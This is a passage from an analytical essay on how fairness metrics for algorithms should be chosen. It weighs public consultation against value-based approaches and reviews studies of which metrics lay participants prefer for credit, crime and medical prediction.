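The impossibility proofs and the disputes among philosophers support the first two steps. The third is a plausible moral claim. Someone who loses a lawsuit may think the judge got it wrong and still accept the ruling because both sides had a proper hearing. Even if one metric were correct, the city would still owe a justification to people who had good reasons to doubt it, so the argument doesn't depend on the World Economic Forum article's claim that fairness is "fluid".

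### Accountability for reasonableness

*Democratizing Algorithmic Fairness* (Wong, 2020) applies this argument to the choice of metric. Wong criticises what he calls the technical view, on which researchers take some idea of fairness as given and build it into software. He objects that people don't all share one idea of fairness, and that different metrics tend to reflect different people's interests. Judges want to know how many of the defendants labelled high-risk will reoffend, while defendants from a minority want no greater chance of a wrong label than anyone else. Members of the public may object to both metrics if courts release more dangerous people as a result. Wong concludes that choosing a metric is first of all a political task. He appeals to the all-affected principle, which holds that people significantly affected by a decision should take part in making it, directly or through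 representatives.

Wong borrows the procedure from accountability for reasonableness, a health care framework that Norman Daniels and James Sabin proposed in 1997. No health system can pay for every treatment, and Daniels and Sabin found no moral principle detailed enough to settle whose claims come first. According to *Does accountability for reasonableness work?*, their premise is that people can agree on fair processes more easily than on principles. Wong sees the same problem in algorithmic fairness, where satisfying every reasonable claim is mathematically impossible.

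The framework sets four conditions. The last column applies them to an imaginary city that uses software to flag welfare claims.

| Condition | What it requires | For the city's choice of metric |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Decision-makers publish their decision and the reasons for it | Name the metric, explain the choice, and say which groups gain and lose |
| Relevance | The reasons appeal to evidence and principles that fair-minded people accept as relevant | Defend the metric by its effects on claimants and public funds, not by what suits the software's supplier |
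| Revision and appeals | People can challenge the decision, and new evidence or arguments can change it | Let claimants contest the metric as well as their own cases, and review it once error rates are known |
| Regulation | A public authority enforces the other three conditions | Give an outside body the power to reject the choice |

Wong makes the publicity condition stricter by requiring companies to explain in plain language who benefits and who suffers. If a company cannot do so, its choice of metric is illegitimate. In the earlier fraud example, the city would have to say that, although 80% of its flags were correct in both groups, an innocent person in group A was four times as likely to face an investigation as one in group B. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) similarly calls for organisations to state their definition of unfairness both mathematically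 and in everyday language. However, companies may not hold the personal data they would need to work out who loses, or may not be allowed to use it.

The relevance condition has attracted the most criticism, because Daniels and Sabin never properly define "fair-minded". They compare fair-minded people to footballers who accept the rules because the rules make for a good game. Wong prefers to replace the condition with the philosopher Gabriele Badano's Full Acceptability, which requires decision-makers to look for reasons acceptable to everyone else who wants terms that all could accept. In practice, they should choose the option that is most acceptable to the people who like it least. They compare individual claims and cannot override those of the most vulnerable for the sake of overall efficiency.

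This condition comes close to determining the metric. An innocent claimant who loses her benefits during an investigation has a much stronger complaint than a taxpayer who pays a few cents more because the city misses some fraud, so the city should give priority to limiting wrongful investigations. Taken literally, the condition might rule out all fraud checks, unless the lost money would have gone to other people in need. Badano drew on the moral philosophy of Thomas Nagel and T. M. Scanlon, and someone who thinks that large benefits to many people can outweigh a harm to a few would reject the condition. That view is reasonable too, so part of Wong's procedure rests on the kind of contested value it was supposed to avoid.

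Wong also distinguishes this procedure from a poll. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues asked people online to vote on which features an algorithm could fairly use. Wong objects that the participants never exchanged reasons, so nobody had to answer anyone else's objections or learn from people harmed by algorithms. But he acknowledges that exchanging reasons may favour people who argue well, and that pressure to reach a consensus can suppress real differences.

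### A concept that stays in dispute

Supporters of consultation sometimes explain the first step of the argument by calling fairness an essentially contested concept. The philosopher W. B. Gallie introduced this term in 1956 for concepts whose proper use people keep disputing, with respectable arguments on several sides and no prospect of resolution. The handbook chapter *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) applies it to fairness, justice and equality. AI policy documents from around the world agree on fairness and justice more than on most other principles, but people who share the abstract idea still disagree about what it requires.

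Essential contestedness differs from ambiguity because the disagreement can remain after both sides clarify their terms. If one person uses "bank" for a lender and another for the side of a river, they have nothing to argue about once they notice. ProPublica and Northpointe, by contrast, could have understood each other's metrics perfectly and still disagreed about what courts owe defendants.

The label describes a kind of dispute and doesn't show that every side is equally right. Chowdhury and Klautzer (2025), in *Shaping an adaptive approach to address the ambiguity of fairness in AI*, go further. They call fairness "inherently fluid" and want every definition to emerge from discussion with stakeholders. In their framework, stakeholders first agree on what fairness means for a particular use. Analysts then translate that definition into formulas and agree with stakeholders on how far results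 may depart from it. Once decisions have taken effect, everyone checks whether the results match the original definition and, if they don't, revises the definition or the formulas. Stakeholders' influence depends on what is at stake for them, so users of a film recommender might only receive information, while defendants would share control over a tool like COMPAS.

But Chowdhury and Klautzer also suggest that COMPAS might have produced more equitable results if its designers had equalised error rates. They can say this without consulting any defendants, which is hard to explain if definitions of fairness come only from consultation. It makes more sense if consultation is one of several ways to learn what is fair.

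### Cakes, trials and lotteries

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) distinguishes three ways a procedure can be related to a just result, which helps to separate these possibilities.

Perfect procedural justice has an independent standard for the right result and a procedure that is sure to reach it. If equal slices of cake are fair, the person who cuts the cake should take the last slice, because she will then cut it equally. Imperfect procedural justice has an independent standard but no infallible procedure. A criminal trial should convict the guilty and nobody else, but even a well-run trial can reach the wrong verdict. Pure procedural justice has no independent standard, and the result is fair because people followed a fair procedure, as in an honest lottery.

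Nobody claims that consultation is as reliable as the rule for cutting cake, so the question is whether it resembles a trial or a lottery. Daniels and Sabin lean towards the lottery when they write that a fair process "determines for us what counts as fair outcome". Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, treat AI as a case of imperfect procedural justice, like a trial. Wong's account has elements of both. He expects the answer to emerge from public deliberation, but he also wants people to be able to revise it because they may have made a mistake. This second part resembles a trial, since a lottery winner doesn't have to return the prize when new evidence shows that someone else deserved it more.

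Another problem with the lottery model is that one can say before any consultation that it would be unfair to investigate only immigrants, whereas nobody can say before a draw who ought to win. A lottery is also fair only under certain conditions, such as honest tickets and voluntary entry, and people who depend on welfare can hardly choose not to enter.

The trial model avoids these difficulties but weakens the case for consultation. If consultation is only a way to find the right metric, a city should replace it with expert analysis wherever experts do better. Wielinga and Buijsman make this criticism of all arguments that justify participation by its results.

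A defender can reply that consultation makes a choice legitimate rather than fair. An elected parliament can pass an unfair law that citizens have reason to obey while campaigning against it. Likewise, a proper procedure could entitle a city to use a metric that later turns out to be unfair. *Priority Setting in Health Care* questions Daniels's claim that accountability for reasonableness produces decisions that are fair as well as legitimate. The four-step argument supports only legitimacy, because its third step concerns what people can accept, and people can have good reason to accept a decision that is wrong.

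### The value of a voice

Wielinga and Buijsman think there is a reason to consult people even when it doesn't improve the result. Their argument is relational, meaning it concerns how people stand towards one another. According to the political theorist Iris Marion Young, people dominate others when they set the conditions under which those others act and the others have no such power in return. On this view, officials who choose a fraud algorithm without involving the claimants dominate them, even if they choose well. Wielinga and Buijsman therefore require that the people affected have a voice and that decision-makers take it seriously.

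They also cite a 2019 study by Lee and colleagues on how people judge procedures. Explaining an algorithm's rules for dividing goods did not make the algorithm seem fairer to participants. Letting them discuss and change the division did, although 80% of the groups changed nothing. Having a say may have mattered in itself, or the participants may have discovered that they could not find a better division.

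In *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026), Fulay, Ravi and colleagues tested something similar with 181 participants and proposals about work, such as a higher minimum wage. Some participants used a display that let them hear other people describe the experiences behind their opinions. These participants judged the decisions more legitimate than the others did, even though every participant encountered decisions they had opposed.

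These findings concern whether people think a procedure is fair. A company could use the same kind of display to win acceptance for a bad decision. *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* (2026) warns that people may see a definition of fairness as illegitimate if outsiders impose it, which is a good practical reason to involve those people. But people can accept a procedure that is unfair to them, particularly if they have never known a better one.

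### Whom to consult

Any consultation needs rules about who takes part and how much each person's view counts. Suppose a city of 100,000 residents includes 5,000 welfare claimants. A panel of 20 drawn by lot from all residents would have one claimant on average. Reserving half the seats for claimants would raise that to ten, and drawing only from claimants would raise it to 20. If claimants mostly want to limit wrongful investigations and other residents mostly want to catch fraud, the city's choice of selection rule may decide the result before the discussion starts.

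The city could hold another consultation on who should sit on the panel, but it would first have to decide whom to invite to that one. Political theorists call this the boundary problem. The all-affected principle helps only a little, because taxpayers, caseworkers and claimants' children are all affected to different degrees. Wong leaves open whether non-citizens should take part, which could matter a great deal in a fraud check that flags immigrants more often.

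*The ethical canary*, which discusses health care, makes the general point that reasonable people disagree about procedures too. This casts doubt on the premise that procedures are easier to agree on than principles. Ways of choosing representatives also have different merits. Wielinga and Buijsman note that people may more readily accept representatives they have elected, while a lottery may produce representatives who resemble them more closely. Following Young, they want disadvantaged groups to be guaranteed representation, but this requires deciding which groups are disadvantaged.

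A defender of consultation can reply that these values are modest compared with a full theory of justice. People with opposite views on taxation accept the same elections, and a follower of Rawls can agree with someone who thinks people should get what they deserve that everyone affected counts equally. This reply shows that a procedure can rest on fewer assumptions than a derived metric, but "everyone counts equally" is compatible with all three panels.

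### Unfair agreements and unequal power

A properly composed panel can still agree on something unfair. If 15 of its 20 members belong to group B, they could vote for a policy under which nearly all the wrongful investigations fall on group A. In *“Democratizing AI” and the Concern of Algorithmic Injustice*, Lin (2024) reports that the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich objects to direct public control of AI partly because of this risk. A democracy that only adds up votes does not test whether those votes are just, and majority rule can exclude the people whom algorithms already harm.

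Requiring unanimity would protect group A, but it would also let anyone who benefits from the current policy block a change. Wong answers that participants must give reasons the worst-affected people could accept, and group B would have none to offer. This would prevent the unfair result, but only because the rule about reasons has a value judgement built into it.

Powerful organisations can also steer a consultation without outvoting anyone. The city might ask its panel to choose between two metrics but not to decide whether to use the software. Lin describes "participation washing", in which organisations use the language of participation to legitimise decisions that participants had no real influence over, and warns of a similar "democracy washing". Leaving the decision to elected governments doesn't remove the danger. Lin cites research suggesting that US policy responds more to industry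 and people with the highest incomes than to the working and middle classes.

Lin sees more promise in deliberative mini-publics, in which randomly selected people learn about an issue and discuss it with the help of moderators. In 2019, for example, Britain's National Institute for Health Research convened two citizens' juries on how to trade off the accuracy of AI systems against how well people can understand them. Moderators may reduce the influence of confident speakers. But somebody still chooses the question, and an organisation can follow only the recommendations it likes.

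### The cost of taking part

The people with the most at stake often have little time for consultation. A claimant with two jobs and small children may be unable to attend six evening meetings. Wielinga and Buijsman examine this problem using the work of the philosopher Gaile Pohlhaus, who argues that including disadvantaged people can itself exploit them.

One danger of consultation is that the people consulted do the work while others benefit, as when a company uses claimants' advice to sell its software more easily. Institutions may also keep asking excluded people to repair the results of their own exclusion, which Pohlhaus compares to expecting wheelchair users to become architects so that buildings will have ramps. The people consulted may have to meet standards of proof that don't suit what they know. For instance, when people of colour describe subtle everyday slights, listeners may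 ask them to prove that none was a misunderstanding. And people invited by the office that pays their benefits may feel unable to refuse.

Wielinga and Buijsman recommend paying participants and recording their views so anyone can check whether those views had any effect. They would also involve people mainly in decisions about whether and how to use a system, since helping to design it takes more work and may benefit the developer more. Officials can spend time learning about claimants' lives instead of waiting for claimants to explain them. But some people are too ill to take part, and Wielinga and Buijsman accept that asking them would be unfair. Someone else then has to represent their interests and may get them wrong, which is the risk consultation was meant to reduce.

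### Who may choose the values

These objections don't show that a city should start from an account of values instead, because somebody has to choose that account. Suppose an official is convinced that Rawls was right and derives a fairness metric from his theory. A resident who believes people should get what they deserve can ask what entitles the official to impose that theory on her. Being right about fairness doesn't by itself give the official authority over people who disagree, just as a doctor may know which treatment is best for a patient and still need the patient's consent.

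An elected legislature is an obvious candidate for this authority. Himmelreich argues that special procedures for AI are redundant because democratic institutions already exist. Wielinga and Buijsman reply that laws leave many important choices open. A law requiring watermarks on AI-generated text, for example, would not mean that voters had decided to let companies replace translators with AI. Similarly, a general ban on discrimination may leave the choice of fairness metric to whoever runs the system. Wielinga and Buijsman cite research on Dutch municipalities where civil servants developed algorithms without a decision by elected politicians.

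The problem of entitlement is therefore as serious for an account of values as the problem of composition is for consultation, but it doesn't apply equally to every moral claim. Some moral requirements need nobody's authorisation. For example, an official doesn't have to win a vote before refusing to use race as a reason to flag people. The problem has more force against the claim that a moral theory settles every detail, such as whether a false positive gap of three points is acceptable.

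Some accounts of values also require hearing from the people affected. *Fairness as Equal Concession* (van Nood and Yeomans, 2021) adapts the philosopher Christopher McMahon's theory that an institution is fair if everyone has given up about the same amount, judged from their own points of view. The paper applies this theory to a skin cancer diagnosis tool whose training data include few images of non-white skin. Every patient gives up some reliability when a machine generalises from other people's cases, but non-white patients give up much more.

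Past concessions also count, though the usual metrics ignore them. If one group has endured far more wrongful investigations than another for ten years, equal false positive rates from now on would not make their concessions equal. A city would have to ask people to learn what they have given up. Van Nood and Yeomans don't expect the answers to settle everything, because reasonable people may still disagree about whether the concessions are equal, and that disagreement can't be resolved with a formula.

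### Values as limits

A middle position uses values to rule out some options, whatever stakeholders prefer, and consultation to choose among the rest. Wong's view already has this form, since he assumes that the competing interests are all morally defensible but holds that some interests are not. Rawls similarly argues that, within the range that justice allows, a law is just because a legitimate legislature passed it.

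The limits can apply to how data is used as well as to results. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) distinguishes discriminatory uses, which are prohibited, from protective uses, which are allowed within limits. For example, a city might forbid its software to flag anyone because of ethnicity but let auditors use ethnicity to compare error rates.

The earlier fraud example, in which 700 people committed fraud, shows how the division of labour could work.

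| Policy | Fraud cases caught | Innocent people flagged in group A | Innocent people flagged in group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original software | 420 | 15% | 3.75% |
| Raise group B's rate to match | 420 | 15% | 15% |
| Flag fewer people in both groups | 325 | 8% | 3.1% |
| Lower group A's rate to match | 195 | 3.75% | 3.75% |

Suppose the city sets two limits. A policy must not make innocent people worse off without benefiting anyone, which excludes the second policy. It also must not give any innocent person more than a 10% chance of being investigated, which excludes the first. A panel then chooses between the third and fourth policies, which both meet the limits. The third catches 130 more fraudsters than the fourth, but under it innocent people in group A are more likely to be investigated than those in group B. Whichever policy the panel chooses, people who preferred the other have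 at least had a chance to argue for it.

The 10% ceiling largely determined the outcome, though. A 5% ceiling would have left the panel only the fourth policy, with nothing to choose, while a 20% ceiling would have let it keep the original software. The first limit is also disputable, since some egalitarians think equal risk has value even if it makes nobody better off. Whoever sets the limits therefore faces the same question as an official who picks a whole theory, which is what entitles them to decide. A constitutional court could set the limits, but then judges would be choosing the values.

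The limits must also be compatible with one another. If a city required equal false positive rates, equal true positive rates and equal precision, it would usually have no usable policy, as the impossibility proofs show.

A panel may also fail to agree. The city would then need a default, such as the remaining policy with the lowest risk to innocent people. But anyone who preferred the default would have a reason to refuse every compromise, so the choice of default would affect the negotiations from the start.

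## Studies of the metrics that affected people choose

If a city wanted a panel to choose its fairness metric, it would first have to explain the options to people who had never heard of them. Researchers have tried explaining metrics to people in small studies, and in one they also asked groups to reach a unanimous decision. Other researchers have used surveys and experiments to find out which metrics ordinary people favour, with conflicting results.

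### Eighteen people and eight metrics

Lin Luo and colleagues at the University of Glasgow and Fujitsu tested *EARN Fairness* with 18 people, aged 18 to 47, who had no background in AI. The participants examined a simple model that predicts whether an applicant has good or bad credit. The model was trained on the German loan records that Verma and Rubin used, and it is right 76% of the time.

In a one-hour session, each person explored the model's decisions on a screen that explained eight metrics in words and pictures, then ranked their three favourite metrics. Six of the metrics compare groups, and the other two, counterfactual fairness and consistency, concern individuals. Consistency is high if the model gives each applicant the same prediction as the five applicants most similar to her.

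| Metric | First choice | In the top three |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional statistical parity | 7 | 15 |
| Counterfactual fairness | 6 | 8 |
| Consistency | 5 | 10 |
| Equalised odds | 1 | 9 |
| Equal opportunity | 1 | 7 |
| Equal false positive rates | 0 | 3 |
| Predictive parity | 0 | 3 |
| Statistical parity | 0 | 2 |

(Two people put two metrics joint first, and one of them would have chosen among three others depending on the data, so the totals are slightly higher than 18 and 54.)

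Researchers use statistical parity more than any other metric, but none of the participants put it first. Most wanted to compare people who were alike in something relevant to a loan, such as their job or savings. Some ruled out equal opportunity because it protects only applicants with good credit. Baumann and colleagues found that this metric assumes only people who would repay have a claim to a loan, and these participants rejected that assumption.

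One participant saw a problem with the most popular choice. Age affects credit history and employment, so comparing only applicants who are alike in those respects can hide a disadvantage that comes from age.

The support for counterfactual fairness is harder to interpret because participants seem to have had a simpler version of the test in mind. The full test changes an applicant's group and whatever follows from it, such as her credit history. One participant liked the metric because "the overall information for this person is still not changed" when only the personal characteristic changes. That describes a swap test, like the one Verma and Rubin ran by changing only the applicant's sex. A lender can pass such a test by giving sex almost no weight. Another participant noticed that swapping a characteristic hardly changed the predictions, although the gap between age groups was easy to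 see.

Participants also set the largest gap they would accept. For gaps between groups, the average was about nine percentage points, but answers ranged from 0 to 30. Eight of the 18 found the material mentally demanding, and one called comparing the metrics "mind-twisting".

### Three negotiations

Luo and colleagues then divided the participants into three teams of six, spreading people with similar preferences across the teams so that each team would have something to negotiate. Each team had an hour to choose or define a metric that every member approved.

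Team 1 dropped the less popular metrics by majority vote until two remained, conditional statistical parity and counterfactual fairness, with three supporters each. One member objected that a group metric can favour one of two people with the same income just because her group has fewer approvals. Another suggested that it would be selfish to care only about fairness to individuals. The team agreed to apply conditional statistical parity first and keep counterfactual fairness as a backup for reassessing applicants who complained.

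In Team 2, each member presented three favourite metrics, and nobody changed their mind. A vote on a shared list also failed, because members would accept only a unanimous result. The member who had criticised conditional statistical parity for overlooking the effects of age then ended the deadlock by proposing a compromise built on that metric, followed by a check on individuals. Five of the six members wanted counterfactual fairness for this check and one wanted to add consistency, so the team included both.

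Team 3, which was one member short, held a debate that two people dominated. One of them argued that, above all, a decision should stay the same whatever the applicant's age, sex or foreign-worker status, and eventually persuaded the others. The team therefore ranked counterfactual fairness first and conditional statistical parity second.

### What the teams left undecided

All three teams succeeded at the task, and they agreed on more than one might expect. Each wanted to compare groups and also check how individuals were treated, and none wanted to compare raw approval rates. But their combinations of metrics leave much of the conflict unresolved.

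Suppose a bank has 100 native-born and 100 immigrant applicants with long credit histories. Its software ignores origin and approves anyone with savings above €2,000, so 80 of the native-born and 60 of the immigrants get loans. The software passes the swap test but fails conditional statistical parity by 20 points. To close the gap, the bank lowers the savings threshold for immigrants to €1,000 and approves 80 of them too. Ten native-born applicants with savings between €1,000 and €2,000 can now complain that they would have got a loan as immigrants. Under Team 1's rule, the bank would judge them a second time and find that they were right. If it then approved all ten, 90 of the native-born would have loans, creating a new gap of ten points.

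Team 3's order of priority would presumably stop the bank from lowering its requirements for immigrants. The order therefore matters, and the other two teams chose the opposite one. The bank could also avoid the problem by counting savings as a legitimate reason for treating people differently. The gap would then disappear without any change in the bank's decisions, because applicants with similar savings already get the same answer. But whether savings are a legitimate reason is the kind of moral question the metric was supposed to help answer.

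The teams had to agree on a metric but not on how large a gap between subgroups to tolerate, and their members still disagreed about the latter. When the members of Team 2 had worked alone, the largest gap they would accept between subgroups, such as young women and older men, ranged from 0 to 30 points. Three of the six would have accepted a system with a gap of eight points.

Participants also had little at stake when they combined metrics. Nobody in the room would lose a loan because of the compromise, and no lender had to make it work. The negotiations show that people without training can discuss these metrics intelligently and find common ground within an hour. They give less reason to think that the agreement would hold in the first case where the two metrics conflict.

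### When people can change the menu

In the first study, experts had drawn up the list of metrics. The Glasgow researchers later gave participants more choice, in two steps. Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026), in *I think this is fare*, first released in September 2025, let people decide which features of an applicant to check for unfairness, pick a different metric for each feature, set a tolerance and define their own metrics. They recruited 30 people and analysed the answers of 26.

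Experts who use the German records usually check for unfairness by age, sex and foreign-worker status. The study's participants chose six features each on average, and together they chose 19 of the 20 available. Fifteen wanted to check whether the model disadvantaged people based on whether they had a registered telephone, which some thought had nothing to do with repaying a loan.

Twenty of the 26 people used different metrics for different features. One person chose consistency for credit history, equal opportunity for foreign workers, conditional statistical parity for sex, and a custom metric for loan purpose. Of the 128 pairings of a feature with a metric, 31 used counterfactual fairness, 28 a custom metric and 20 equal opportunity, while nobody chose statistical parity.

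The custom metrics were mostly combinations of existing ones, and some rested on mistaken assumptions. One participant wrongly thought that a system satisfying either counterfactual fairness or consistency would also satisfy the other. Software that ignores sex passes the swap test for counterfactual fairness, but it can still violate consistency by approving an applicant with savings of €2,001 and refusing an almost identical one with €1,999.

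Participants who chose equalised odds for foreign workers would accept a deviation of only 3.2% on average, whereas experts often allow 10% or 20%. The model's test data covered only 200 applicants, so a single decision can determine whether the model meets such a low tolerance. In a group of 20, for example, one decision changes the approval rate by five percentage points.

The researchers told participants that metrics might conflict and invited them to reconsider their priorities, which ten did. A ranking helps, but it doesn't show how much of the first priority someone would give up to get more of the second. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that many of the metrics people combined are mathematically incompatible. They suggest giving the metrics weights or an order of precedence, or showing people the available compromises. Any of these would require participants to make a further choice.

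The researchers analyzed the answers of 26 people and left out four others, who thought a model was fair if it assessed applicants on their ability to afford the loan. These four cared about which information the model used, not how its results compared across groups, so their answers didn't fit a study of fairness of outcomes.

Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, allowed for such views by asking 18 people to describe fairness in their own words before introducing the usual eight metrics. The participants then turned their ideas into 47 criteria that a computer could check, with help from the researchers and a purpose-built program.

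| Type of criterion | Criteria | People who created one |
|---|---|---|
| An existing metric | 15 | 8 |
| A combination of existing metrics | 8 | 6 |
| A new measure of outcomes | 6 | 5 |
| A rule about which information the model may use, or how much weight to give it | 18 | 12 |

The most common type was thus a rule about the model's inputs. Ten of these 18 rules banned certain information, such as sex, foreign-worker status or telephone registration. One can check such a rule without looking at any of the model's decisions, so it isn't a fairness metric. It also guarantees little about the results. The invented bank with 200 applicants could ignore where people were born, decide by credit history, and still approve 60% of the native-born and 40% of immigrants. Some participants might not object to that. One wanted the bank to consider savings and salary but not sex, telephone or the purpose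 of the loan, and could understand why it might treat some age groups as riskier.

Three people invented measures based on the share of good borrowers whom the bank refuses. They calculated this share for all applicants together, so a bank could meet the standard even if every good borrower it refused came from one group.

Participants in this study also chose statistical parity, but only in combination with other metrics. Two people combined it with counterfactual fairness in three criteria. One of these required that swapping an applicant's sex should never change the prediction and that men and women should have equal chances of approval. Both requirements are easy to sympathise with, but meeting them together can mean giving up useful information. Suppose the invented bank applied the same two requirements to origin and had only credit history to go on. Since 80% of its native-born applicants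 and 40% of its immigrant applicants have long histories, it could equalise their approval rates without using origin only by ignoring credit history too, approving people with long and short histories at the same rate.

All eight combined criteria required a system to pass every part. But of the 13 people who ranked their separate criteria, only two insisted that a fair system must meet them all. People seem to be stricter about the parts of a single criterion than about their whole list, though this may be an effect of the program's layout as much as a considered view.

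### Inferring a metric from choices between algorithms

The Glasgow results contradict an influential earlier experiment. Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, found that statistical parity matched people's idea of fairness better than the other metrics they tested, both for predicting crime and for predicting skin cancer. They had expected equal error rates to match best for crime and equal accuracy to match best for medicine.

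In each test, participants saw the race, sex and true outcome of ten imaginary people, along with two algorithms' predictions for them, and had to say which algorithm was more discriminatory. The two algorithms were always equally accurate. Participants were not asked to name a metric, but their answers reveal a preference, as an invented test for crime prediction shows.

| | Algorithm 1 | Algorithm 2 |
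|---|---|---|
| Men labelled high-risk | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Women labelled high-risk | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Reoffenders missed | 1 of 3 men, 0 of 1 woman | None |
| Others wrongly labelled high-risk | 0 of 2 men, 1 of 4 women | 2 of 2 men, 0 of 4 women |

Someone who judges by statistical parity will call algorithm 2 more discriminatory, because it labels every man high-risk and only one woman. Someone who cares about equal shares of missed reoffenders will say algorithm 1 is. One answer isn't enough to identify the metric a person uses, because algorithm 2 also makes both of its mistakes about men, so someone who wanted equal accuracy would call it more discriminatory too. After each answer, a program picked whichever of 9,262 possible tests would best separate the remaining explanations. Each person needed at most 20 tests, where a random series would have taken hundreds. About 100 online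 workers completed the tests for each of the two settings.

The method can only find a metric that is among the candidates. The main experiment had four: statistical parity, equal accuracy, equal false discovery rates and equal false negative rates. In the invented test, a person might choose algorithm 2 because it wrongly labels both of the harmless men high-risk. That person is concerned about false positive rates, but the program would have matched them with the closest of the four candidates. Srivastava and colleagues tested false positive rates in separate experiments that left out statistical parity, so they never compared the two directly.

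Participants also had no way to express the preferences that were most popular in Glasgow. They knew only the ten people's race, sex, outcome and prediction, so they couldn't compare defendants with similar criminal records or patients with similar symptoms. With so little information, it is natural to count how many people in each group got a bad label.

Srivastava and colleagues ran another version of the test to check whether statistical parity had come out ahead only because it is the easiest metric to compute at a glance. This version explained the alternatives and displayed the figures for each, and statistical parity still came out ahead. Their finding therefore seems sound as a comparison among four metrics, but it doesn't show that people prefer statistical parity to metrics the test left out.

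### Asking groups at risk of discrimination

MAMMOth is an EU-funded project that aims to help developers detect and reduce bias. *Altering Power Relations in Defining AI Fairness* (Gibin, 2025) describes part of the project's work as translating the concerns of vulnerable groups into technical requirements. The project reached groups that the other studies mostly did not look for, including migrants, unemployed people, ethnic minorities and women at risk of social exclusion.

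Gibin, Krasanakis and Grumodas (2025), in *Negotiating AI fairness*, report on 29 interviews with experts, a survey with 171 complete responses, and six workshops with 59 participants in all. They also asked people to rank four metrics by importance: equal approval rates, equal true positive rates, equal true negative rates and equal accuracy. Computer scientists had selected the metrics, and social scientists had helped to put them into everyday language. For financial decisions, equal true positive rates (equal opportunity) ranked first by a statistically significant margin, whereas only one of the 18 people in the first Glasgow study had put that metric first. For checking people's identity from photographs, equal accuracy, equal true positive rates and equal true negative rates mattered about equally. Equal approval rates (statistical parity) ranked lower in both settings.

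The four studies that compared metrics therefore have four different winners.

| Study | How people chose | What they could choose from | Most favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues | Judged which of two algorithms was more discriminatory | Four group metrics, never named in the basic version | Statistical parity |
| *EARN Fairness* | Ranked metrics after an explanation | Six group and two individual metrics | Conditional statistical parity |
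| Luo and colleagues, with 26 people | Matched metrics to features | The same eight, or their own | Counterfactual fairness |
| Gibin and colleagues, on finance | Ranked plain descriptions | Four group metrics | Equal opportunity |

The options a study offers affect its results, since nobody can choose conditional statistical parity if it isn't one of them. But the studies also differ in the decision at stake, the country, the participants and the wording, so they don't show that the method of asking determines the answer. For example, "discriminatory" may make people think of groups, while "fair" may make them think of individuals. To separate these influences, researchers would have to divide one set of people at random and ask each group about the same case in a different way.

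Direct questions also have weaknesses. The 26 participants in the later Glasgow study read descriptions of each metric's strengths and limitations, which may have influenced their choices. Those descriptions drew on comments from participants in earlier studies, so the earlier participants' opinions could have affected the later group's answers.

Participants in the MAMMOth workshops raised concerns that no choice of metric would address. They wanted a human to make the final decision and enough flexibility for personal circumstances to count. None of the experts had mentioned flexibility, though one who had run workshops with lenders and borrowers recalled that the lenders wanted AI to be systematic while the borrowers wanted it to be compassionate. A bank that equalised its true positive rates would have given borrowers the metric they ranked highest without addressing what they asked for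 in conversation.

It can also be hard to tell whether the answers given in a workshop are the participants' own. In these workshops, one participant admitted using ChatGPT to produce answers during the first part of a session.

### What people know about the groups

People's judgements also depend on what they know about the groups they are comparing. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked participants to rate three versions of a system that predicts cancer in patients of two races. In a typical question, a model trained only on patients of race A was right 88% of the time, and a model trained only on patients of race B was right 78%. A hospital could use a system with 88% accuracy for both races, one with 83% for both, or one with 88% for race A and 78% for race B.

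When participants had no information about separate models, or when those models were equally accurate, they preferred a system that was equally accurate for both races. When they saw a ten-point accuracy gap between the separate models, they gave the highest average rating to the system that kept the gap. They clearly preferred that system to one with equal accuracy at the lower level, but their preference for it over one with equal accuracy at the higher level was weaker and not always statistically significant.

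Participants' judgments also depended on how much training data there was for each race. If one race had more data and better predictions, participants were less sure that the gap was fair, presumably because the hospital could have collected more data about the other race. If a race had more data but still got worse predictions, they were more willing to accept the gap as a sign that its cases were harder to predict. Their reasoning resembles Hedden's in the coin example.

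But the preference for keeping the gap is odd. In the typical question, a system that is right 88% of the time for everyone helps patients of race B and leaves patients of race A no worse off. It is hard to think of a theory of justice on which the unequal system is fairer. Tong and colleagues suggest that participants treated the original gap as a reference point and judged the options by their distance from it. Participants may also have doubted that 88% was achievable for race B, in which case their ratings reflected how believable the system's stated accuracy was as much as how fair the system was.

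The result is weak evidence about the general public. Of the 380 people who started the survey, 85 completed it and passed the checks for careful answers, and most of those 85 rated their knowledge of machine learning as above average. The experiment also concerned equal accuracy, so it isn't direct evidence of whether people favour statistical parity in the sense of equal selection rates.

### From preferences to fairness

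The small samples limit what the Glasgow studies can show about other people. If one person in ten put statistical parity first, a random group of 18 would include none of them about 15% of the time. The participants were also volunteers from one area, mostly young and well educated, rather than a random sample. The three studies agree in many respects, but they aren't independent, because they share several researchers, a dataset, a type of model and a list of eight metrics. Gibin and colleagues likewise describe their survey as exploratory and not representative.

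The term "affected people" also fits most participants only loosely. In the larger Glasgow study, 16 of the 30 people recruited had never applied for a loan. The researchers didn't tell participants how the model would rate them, because people tend to find a system fairer when it favours them. This removes one source of bias, but it also removes the experience of being refused, which is a large part of what affected people are supposed to contribute. By contrast, one MAMMOth participant feared getting "a lower rating just because of my migration status", and another felt comfortable with AI decisions because he was young, white, male and educated.

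A large and representative survey about real decisions would remove these limits, but it would still measure what people prefer. Srivastava and colleagues describe their work as descriptive ethics, the study of what people believe about morality, but they also argue that the most appropriate metric is the one that reflects people's idea of fairness. *Where Is the Normative Proof?* (2020) criticises this step for treating people as good judges of what is actually fair and using their reactions to test the mathematics. The cancer experiment gives reason to doubt that people are good judges of this, since participants gave high ratings to an inequality that benefited nobody.

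Gibin and colleagues conclude that fairness has no objective definition. Their interviews and workshops show that people disagree about it, sometimes sharply. But they started from the idea that fairness is something people perceive and negotiate, so they had largely assumed their conclusion.

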